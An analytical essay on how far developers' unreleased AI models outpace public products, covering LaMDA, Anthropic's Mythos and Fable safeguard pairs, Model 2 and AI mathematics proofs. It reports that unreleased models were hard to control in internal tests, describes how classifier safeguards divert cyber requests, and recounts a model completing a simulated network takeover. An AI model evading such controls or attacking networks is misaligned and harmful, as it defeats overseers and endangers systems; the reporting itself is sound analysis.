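Reporters and people inside the company also gave commercial reasons. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, had told staff that wrong answers posed a greater risk to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. The New York Times reported the same month that managers saw chatbots as a threat to the search business. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on adverts beside search results.

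According to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed Google to give the public access to the chatbot, but Google repeatedly refused. At least once, executives told them it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men had left by the time Thoppilan and colleagues published the LaMDA paper, which says in a footnote that the two did their work on it while at Google. They founded Character.AI, a start-up that opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

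The risk of losing search revenue explains fairly well why Google withheld LaMDA, but not why it withheld image generators like Imagen and Parti, which posed little threat to search. OpenAI, which had no search business, also held back its best image model in December 2021. *GLIDE* (2021) describes that model, a 3.5-billion-parameter predecessor of DALL-E 2, and explains that OpenAI released only a smaller version trained on filtered images. Concern about the misuse of image models was common among developers at the time.

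The timing of Google's change of policy suggests that competition mattered a lot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Google probably hadn't solved the problem of factual errors in that time. Its earlier concerns may still have been sincere. Once the public had ChatGPT, withholding LaMDA prevented less harm and hurt Google's competitive position more, so the same concerns could reasonably lead to a different decision.

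### Was Google really ahead?

Published scores on general language tests in late 2021 and on image quality in mid-2022 suggest that Google and DeepMind had better models than the public could use. They don't show that Google was ahead of other developers' unreleased models, or that it could have made a better chatbot than ChatGPT.

OpenAI had already finished pretraining GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. In March 2023, it reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT. The best earlier result was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained to follow instructions. Google's best published model was therefore about five points ahead of GPT-3.5 but eleven points behind GPT-4, which was still unreleased when ChatGPT came out. Google may also have had a better model that it never published. But anyone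 who compared PaLM with ChatGPT to judge which company was ahead was comparing an internal Google model with a public OpenAI one.

Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to how useful a chatbot would be. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several replies to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model rates highly. In early 2022 OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

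Google also had crowd workers rate LaMDA's replies, in 6,400 conversations for quality and 8,000 for safety. It used these ratings to teach LaMDA to score its own possible replies, discard unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest. It also used them to select good conversations for further training, but not for reinforcement learning. All the human-labelled data was less than 0.001% of the size of the pretraining text, and Thoppilan and colleagues expected more labelled data to improve the results.

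They also saw that most of the people who tried to provoke bad replies found common faults but not rare ones, a problem that more paid testers would only partly solve. A public product is a much better way to find rare faults, because its users try things that no tester would think of. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and it used customers' requests to train its models to follow instructions. ChatGPT then attracted a million users in five days. Almost none of the billions of people who used Google's other products had talked to LaMDA.

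Google announced **Bard**, which used a smaller version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and gave it first to selected testers. An advert showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters reported the mistake. People in the United States and Britain could sign up to use Bard from 21 March, 22 months after Google first showed LaMDA.

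The mistake in the advert was of the kind that the LaMDA researchers had measured a year earlier. But one wrong answer is weak evidence about a model, and Microsoft's demonstration of its new Bing chatbot in the same week also contained errors. Google's replacement of LaMDA in Bard with PaLM 2, a newer model, by May 2023 is more informative. The company presumably didn't think the chatbot it had withheld for two years was good enough to compete.

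Google could hardly have responded to ChatGPT in ten weeks without the trained staff and large models it already had. But it had passed up the experience of running a chatbot for the public, and it lost some of the people who most wanted to build one. Its publications also helped its competitors. GPT-3, for example, was built on the Transformer, a language model design that Google published in 2017.

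### Withholding access and withholding knowledge

A developer that doesn't release a model can withhold access to it, knowledge of what it can do, or both. Google mostly withheld only access. Anyone who read its papers in 2022 could learn how large its models were, how well they did on standard tests and where they failed. Outsiders could therefore see that there was a capability gap and reasonably estimate its size, at least at the time of each paper.

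Published results were still a poor substitute for access, because Google chose the tests and nobody outside the company could try different ones. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, published conversations with it and claimed that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim. Other people could read the transcripts but couldn't ask LaMDA their own questions or check whether Lemoine had led it towards the answers he wanted.

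Gopher shows how public forecasts can lag behind when a developer withholds knowledge of a model as well as the model itself. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but published nothing about it for a year. In September 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted how well the best AI system would do on MMLU. On average, they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. If progress between those dates were steady, the best system would reach Gopher's 60.0% in about December 2022, two years after DeepMind trained it.

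Gopher had existed for nine months when the forecasters made that prediction, and a model with the level of capability they were forecasting was already in a Google data centre. DeepMind may not have run the test until later, so perhaps its own staff didn't know the exact score either. Still, knowing about the model would probably have moved the forecast by more than a year, even if the forecasters couldn't use it.

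The unreleased models that Axios described in November 2026 are more like Gopher in the year before its paper was published than like Imagen or PaLM, because outsiders had no paper reporting the models' scores.

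## Capability missing from public products built on the same model

A developer can release its best model and still keep some of that model's capability from the public. Customers use a product that combines the model with other software and limits set by the developer. A test of the product measures all of these together, so a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task.

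Some of these limits remove a lot of capability in one field and almost none elsewhere. Any customer can remove some of the limits by paying more, but not all of them.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

The clearest example is a pair of Anthropic products from June 2026. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure.

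Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for certain kinds of request. For cybersecurity, a first check screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and a second model reviews whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, and the app tells the user about the switch. Software companies that connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal by default but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

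The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests it receives.

Anthropic tested both versions on some of the same benchmarks. All scores in the table are percentages.

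| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions (analysing biological data) | 46.1 | Not reported | 40 |
| Firefox 147 (writing working attacks on a browser) | 88.4 | Not reported | 8.8 |

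In ordinary programming, the safeguards made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they cost Fable 5 3.7 points, because 20.9% of its attempts triggered a classifier and Opus 4.8 had to finish the task. If Fable 5 had matched Opus 4.8's average on those attempts and Mythos 5's average on the rest, its score would have been

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The diverted tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or taking over halfway through may have hurt its work. Chance could also explain part of the difference. When Anthropic and the benchmark's maintainers each tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same software and settings, their results were two points apart.

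These safeguards triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. Terminal-Bench therefore probably overstates the loss for a typical customer, although it is a fair guide for someone who does a lot of command-line work. Biologists have more reason to complain, because the range of biology questions that trigger the switch is "sometimes comically" broad, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

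The loss is largest in cybersecurity. In the Firefox test, a model gets known crashes in an old version of the browser, with some defences removed, and has to turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. Anthropic didn't publish cyber scores for Fable 5, because its classifiers triggered so consistently that it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts in another test, on attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine.

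But even within cybersecurity, the loss depends on the task. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known software flaw from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1%, so diverting these requests removes much less capability.

Fable 5's release gave the public Mythos-level capability in some fields but not in others. In everyday programming, it was about as good as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept off the market in April. For writing attacks on software, customers still had roughly the capability of Opus 4.8. Calculating one release lag from a single release date misses this difference.

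### The 5.1 pair and safeguards that change

Anthropic released its next pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* again describes a single model with different levels of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder set of command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The standard error of each score is up to two points, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

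In the Firefox test, the restricted product, Mythos 5.1, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), up almost ten points since June. The public product, Fable 5.1, still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

In other ways Anthropic loosened the safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. It also lets any customer search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders are more likely to have than attackers, though it still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Loosening safeguards can raise a product's score even if the model hasn't improved, so a rising public score is weaker evidence of technical progress than it looks.

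For a short time, Fable 5 also had a limit that users couldn't see. The first version of its system card said that the measures against frontier AI development "will not be visible to the user". They worked by changing the model's capabilities while it ran. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced them with a visible switch to an Opus model. Hidden weakening is a serious problem for outside testers because they could mistake it for a lack of ability. When the switch is visible, they can at least count how often it happens.

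### Refusals and scores "with fallback"

Similarly, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while chosen testers can use more of its cyber capability. OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model in cybersecurity therefore refers to capability that most of its customers can't use. OpenAI plans to widen access to it through a programme called Daybreak.

A refusal lowers a benchmark score more than a switch to another model does. If Fable 5 had refused every Terminal-Bench 2.1 task that it handed to Opus 4.8, and had still scored 88% on the others, its total would have been about 70% instead of 84.3%. Two developers with equally good models could block the same requests and still score 14 points apart because one of them has another model answer the blocked requests.

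Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has an entry for "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the model's highest effort setting. "With fallback" presumably means that when a safeguard blocks a request, another Claude model answers and its answer counts towards the score. The label describes fairly accurately what customers will get. The score probably slightly understates what Opus 5.5 can do alone, because a weaker model answered some of the requests.

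### Features that arrive later

Sometimes a product lacks a type of input or output that its model can handle. OpenAI showed GPT-4 answering questions about pictures when it launched the model on 14 March 2023, but customers could only send it text. One outside partner, Be My Eyes, got the image feature then, for an app that describes blind people's surroundings to them. OpenAI began offering the feature to paying ChatGPT users on 25 September, more than six months after the launch, and to software developers in November.

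According to OpenAI's later system card for the feature, its training ended in 2022. The delay was therefore mainly due to concerns about safety and deployment, including the risk that people would use GPT-4 to identify strangers in photographs.

The public version of GPT-4 couldn't view images, but a text-only test could hardly have revealed this. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives the model's score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American exam for graduate applicants, as 163 out of 170 with images and 157 without, a small difference.

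ChatGPT users waited over ten months for **GPT-4o's image generation**. OpenAI's launch post of 13 May 2024 included pictures the model had made, some with long passages of readable text, but users didn't get the feature until 25 March 2025. Until then, ChatGPT made pictures with DALL-E 3, an older, separate model that often garbled words.

This capability may not have been ready the whole time. OpenAI chose the examples in the launch post, and it may have improved the image generator a lot before releasing it. Cost may also have contributed to the delay. Within days of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand was overloading the company's chips and that the company would temporarily limit use.

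### Smaller models trained on larger ones

A developer can also sell a smaller model distilled from a larger one. The smaller model usually keeps much, but not all, of the larger model's ability.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which it had trained partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta announced Behemoth at the same time but didn't release it. Meta reported scores of 73.7% for Behemoth and 69.8% for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Behemoth was still in training, so its final score might have been higher.

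Strictly speaking, this case involved an unreleased model, unlike the Fable 5 case. But customers may not realise this, because the unreleased and public models can share a family name and score similarly on easy tests.

### Computing effort

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers can often choose how much of it to pay for. Extra reasoning adds little on a test where the model already scores near the maximum. Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at the low effort setting on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof competition for school students, and 99.8% at three higher settings.

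More effort can lower a model's score. On FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks graded on whether a change is ready to use, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it made more changes that nobody asked for, which counted as failures under the marking rules.

On very hard problems, effort can matter much more. On a fixed budget, AI solved two of FrontierMath's Erdős problems, which are questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, using more than $220,000 of computing, or over $44,000 per solution with failed attempts included.

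Repeated attempts explain why a budget matters so much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, one attempt will probably fail, but 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Someone must also recognise the correct answer among the failures, which is easier in mathematics, where people or software can check a proof, than in business strategy.

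Anyone with enough money can buy most of this advantage, but products also have fixed limits that no customer can pay to exceed. Anthropic notes that outsiders can't reproduce some of its Mythos 5 results through its public API for software developers. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, took the model longer than the one-hour limit when it worked without tools. The longest version of GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a huge list, exceeded the limit of a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

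### The software around the model

A model that works on long tasks needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and decides which earlier information it sees at each step. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing information during long tasks.

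That is a difference of 37 points for the same model on the same day. With the right support, Astra could solve nearly all the games. The higher score is more useful for judging what Astra can do at its best, but the standard score is better for comparing developers because the other models didn't have OpenAI's features.

Such a large effect is probably unusual. In long games, a model can lose track of what it learned earlier, so managing that information well helps a lot. Using several copies of a model at once gave Anthropic smaller gains. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% when it could hand work to other copies of itself. Running the copies also took more computing, so not all of the gain came from better software.

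Outsiders sometimes score at least as high with a model as its developer does. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured Fable 5 at 42.0% with its internal set-up, while the benchmark's public leaderboard listed it at 44.5%.

### What paying or qualifying changes

Anyone choosing a product should test it with its safeguards, its normal limits and the software they plan to use. Comparing developers' technical progress instead requires testing their models without safeguards, with similar effort and equally good software.

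The choice of which version to compare can change how far ahead a company appears to be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points, and Mythos 5 beat it by 4.6. The larger margin may overstate Anthropic's lead, because it compares a model without safeguards with a rival's results under different conditions. Anthropic similarly warns that its cyber scores, measured with all safeguards off, may not be comparable with results from products as sold.

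Limits on effort and software matter less to customers with money and good engineers, who can pay for more attempts or build a better harness. Capability that anyone can buy in this way belongs to the public frontier, even if the standard product lacks it. But customers can't remove hard caps, missing features or safeguards by paying more.

Some customers can get safeguards lifted by qualifying for special access. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Qualifying for Mythos 5.1 could also depend on location, as access was at first limited to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak. These programmes give the chosen organisations more capability without raising the public frontier.

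A company can also sell a narrow use of a restricted model. Claude Security, a product for all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to search their code for flaws and suggest repairs for people to review. Customers get some of the model's defensive ability but cannot freely choose its tasks.

The limits on copying Fable 5 and on building frontier AI models are harder to remove. Anthropic's June announcement described access programmes for cybersecurity and biology, but none for these two areas. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, including for AI research. A rival developer could pay for Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 would answer any request for help with the systems that train a frontier model.

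## How much stronger the unreleased models of 2025 and 2026 were

Where developers have published scores on general tests, their unreleased models were roughly one to six months of ordinary progress ahead of the models they sold. Some were much further ahead on single tasks. The models behind the most striking results, the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, are the hardest to compare with released models because they have no published scores on general tests.

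### OpenAI's olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students. This was worth 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for a gold medal. The model had the same time limit as the students, couldn't use the internet or other software, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI hadn't formally entered the contest, so three former medallists graded the proofs for the company and had to agree on each score. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an unreleased version of its Gemini model, whose proofs the olympiad's own coordinators had graded.

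No public model came close in an ordinary test. When MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new contest problems, compared them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. OpenAI's o3 scored 7.

How long the public frontier took to catch up depends on how much help the public model is allowed. Within days, Huang and Yang got five correct solutions from the same Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, 2025). They made the model draft a proof, look for errors, correct them and repeat until the proof passed several checks in a row. They also gave it hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to try induction. On 1 August Google began selling a faster version of its medal-winning system, which reached only bronze level on the same problems. In late November, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement,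 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download, and reported that it had solved five of the six problems.

Huang and Yang's result suggests that much of the 22-point difference between OpenAI's model and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from how people ran the models rather than from what the models had learned. The advantage of experimental models also looked smaller in programming. At the world finals of a university programming contest in September 2025, GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 of the 12 problems for OpenAI. An experimental model, perhaps related to the olympiad model, solved the remaining problem, which was the hardest.

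### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. The public models to compare it with are Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March and was much better than Opus 4.6 on some tests. The scores below are percentages from Anthropic's system card.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
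|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 |

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 55 points in olympiad mathematics, but another model, already on sale to the public, was almost as good. The gap between public and unreleased models in contest mathematics was therefore close to zero, although a test with scores so near the maximum may not show the full difference. The gap was large in programming, where Mythos Preview scored 20 points higher than either public model at repairing software.

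Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader comparison. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier trend of 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain equals about six months of progress. The title's eight months come instead from a new trend line that Anthropic fitted starting at Opus 4.6. It is 4.28 times as steep as the old one, so two months at the new rate equal more than eight at the old rate. Six months is the safer figure, because the new slope of 67.4 points a year would produce 11 points in two months, and the graph seems to show only eight.

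Both calculations also use the announcement date. Staff had the model on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's internal capability jumped even more abruptly than the graph suggests. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that the jump was a one-time event that raised the whole trend line without speeding up later progress.

METR's time horizons are consistent with a six-month gap but can't confirm it. METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and that of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. If horizons double every four months, going from 12 to 16 hours takes about seven weeks. The gap is therefore at least about seven weeks and could be several times as long.

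The clearest independent evidence comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

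Going from no complete attacks to three in ten looks like a bigger change than going from 16 steps to 22 because small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability q^32. That is about 3% when q is 90% and about 30% when q is 96.3%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a fairly small improvement in reliability can still produce the first complete attack.

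Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly on building working attacks, into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. This is close to the six months on Anthropic's general index, though being ahead of a trend isn't quite the same as being ahead of the best public model.

### Model 2

Anthropic's Model 2 is the best example of how much the size of the gap depends on how capability is measured. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to mid-July, including two unreleased models that the company had no plans to release. Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

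SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls the two models successors to Mythos 5, which suggests finished products waiting for release. But in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many "exploratory versions" that it trains and tests without intending to sell. Staff still used Model 2 heavily for programming and other work, so it counts towards the internal frontier whatever its original purpose.

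On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5. At 15 points a year, that is about 1.2 months of progress.

On CoBench, a test built from Anthropic's own research and engineering work, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Model 2 failed a quarter fewer problems than Mythos 5.

Each CoBench problem is a fault that Anthropic's engineers once tracked down. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the engineers found the answer, and it has to work out the root cause. Another model grades its diagnosis against what the engineers found. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. Model 2's score was a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to 85%.

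The formula behind capability indices makes it possible to compare the two results. On one benchmark, the difference in capability between two models is the difference between the natural logarithms of their odds of success, divided by a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability:

[ln(0.628 / 0.372) − ln(0.503 / 0.497)] / a = 0.51 / a

If *a* is 0.1, Model 2 is about five index points above Mythos 5, or four months of progress. For the gap to be only 1.5 points, *a* would have to be 0.34. So the two results could agree if CoBench scores rise unusually sharply with capability. Scores might do so for several reasons, and the index may understate Model 2 for others.

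One reason is that Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, as thezvi notes. Suppose the full set had 200 problems, Mythos Preview reliably solved 100 of them, and Mythos 5 and Model 2 could solve those too. The two later models would then have scored about 75% and 81% on the full set. Leaving out the easy problems is a sensible way to build a test for strong models, but it makes the margin look larger, in this example 12.5 points instead of about 6.

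The index has the opposite problem, because the best models already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests of research tasks no longer captured increases in capability.

Model 2 may also be a specialist. The index measures ability in many fields, but Anthropic didn't need Model 2 to be good at all of them. thezvi guesses that the company skipped much of the general-skills training a public product would get, and that the index therefore underrates the model for its actual purpose. If Anthropic trained it partly on the company's own code and records, it would also have an advantage on CoBench that wouldn't help anyone outside the company, but that is speculation.

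Both measures are noisy. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an index score of 159.5, with a 95% interval from 156.3 to 165.5. It calculated the interval by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks and recalculating the scores. The difference between two models is probably more certain than either score, because the same choice of benchmarks affects both. But 1.5 points is still very small compared with an interval about nine points wide.

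CoBench scores can also depend on how a model goes about its work. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on a later version of the test, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 ended its investigations too early. Mythos 5 also scored below the older Mythos Preview, even though the selection of problems put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. A difference of a few points on CoBench therefore doesn't mean much, but a difference of 12.5 points is harder to dismiss.

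The staff's impression supports an estimate between the two measures. They found Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That earlier step was very big, and the comparison only sets an upper limit, so thezvi reads too much into it by inferring that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. A fair estimate of its lead is one to four months, with the higher end applying to Anthropic's own engineering work.

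The public seems to have had a model about as capable as Model 2 on the general index within about seven weeks of mid-July. By 1 September Anthropic had released Opus 5, which scored 1.3 points above Mythos 5, and Fable 5.1, whose underlying model scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5. These differences are only roughly comparable with Model 2's 1.5 points, because Anthropic recalculates all scores whenever it adds models. Customers may have waited longer for similar help with the kind of work that CoBench tests, since Anthropic's safeguards divert requests for help with building frontier AI models to a weaker model.

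METR found a similar unevenness when it tested Mythos 5.1 before release. Over ten working days, it gave the model a few of its own tasks and compared its results with those of public models. One task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better at this than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. The model remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model at the time. The model scored only 1.3 points above Opus 5 on Anthropic's index, again about one month of progress.

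These two cases suggest that an unreleased model can be much better than released ones at work with clear, quick feedback, even if its general score is barely higher. That may be enough for a company that mainly wants help with training and debugging.

### The unreleased mathematics models

In autumn 2026, unreleased models became known for solving problems that no person had solved. These results are impressive but hard to compare with what public models can do, because nobody has published results for public models on the same problems with the same amount of computing and expert help.

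The **Riemann hypothesis** is the best-verified case. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 40.9% of those zeros by 1989 and 41.6% some thirty years later. In August 2026 a result credited to Claude reportedly raised the share to 67.2%, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof for all of them.

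He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages, so that a fault in one wouldn't matter. They also confirmed that the statement in the code was the real Riemann hypothesis, which a checker can't do by itself. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

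Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for a solution also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Acceptance may take time, since even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

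The proof is very probably correct, but the checkers couldn't verify which model helped to find it. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement didn't name a version of Claude, and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. The statement that it was an unreleased "research" version comes from Mills's (2026) Axios article of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. This is plausible because Alpöge works at Anthropic, but he may have used more than one version during the roughly six weeks he spent on the problem.

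It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The work produced more than 250,000 pages. An outsider with the same model who lacked his knowledge or that much computing might have made no progress. An expert with a public model and a large budget might have made more progress than people assume, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the olympiad.

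**OpenAI's results** are more numerous but less certain. In September 2026 the company said its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In late November, Eisenstadt and Metz still wrote in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that AI "may" have solved Navier–Stokes.

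Even a correct proof is limited evidence of a model's ability, partly because companies announce successes and rarely say how often they failed. Suppose two companies each try 200 open problems. If one company's model has a 1% chance of solving each problem and the other's has a 2% chance, their chances of solving at least one are 87% and 98%. Both companies would very probably have a proof to announce, so the announcement hardly helps to tell the models apart. The number of successes would help more, but only together with the number of attempts. For the 722 manuscripts, a count of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve would be at least as informative as the proofs.

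Generations of leading mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a weak model would have had almost no chance of proving it, however often it tried. The proof is strong evidence that Claude, with expert guidance, can do original mathematics at the highest level.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence of a model's ability outside mathematics. Mathematics suits current training methods because software can check proofs and give a model clear feedback. Mythos 5.1 did well on METR's speedrun and worse on open-ended research for much the same reason. A model that proves the Riemann hypothesis may be no better than a public one at planning a biology experiment or running a company, and separate tests would be needed to show that it is.

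### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills made the broadest claim about unreleased models and gave the least detail. She said that those at Anthropic and OpenAI were "far more powerful" than anything the companies had released. Her sources, more than two dozen people, said that recent advances had shocked researchers and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. But the models had not yet reached the point of surpassing people in almost every field.

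Neither company's published reply shows how strong the models are. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Both replies are consistent with powerful unreleased models, but the companies could have said the same things if the models were only slightly better than their products.

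Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, so the debate is very likely real, but they are less useful for judging the models. Some of the people Mills cited on the debate worked outside the two companies, and readers can't tell how many of the others had used the models. Mills gives no test scores, names no model and doesn't say which public model the sources had in mind. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier, so anyone comparing the unreleased models with an older product would have exaggerated the gap.

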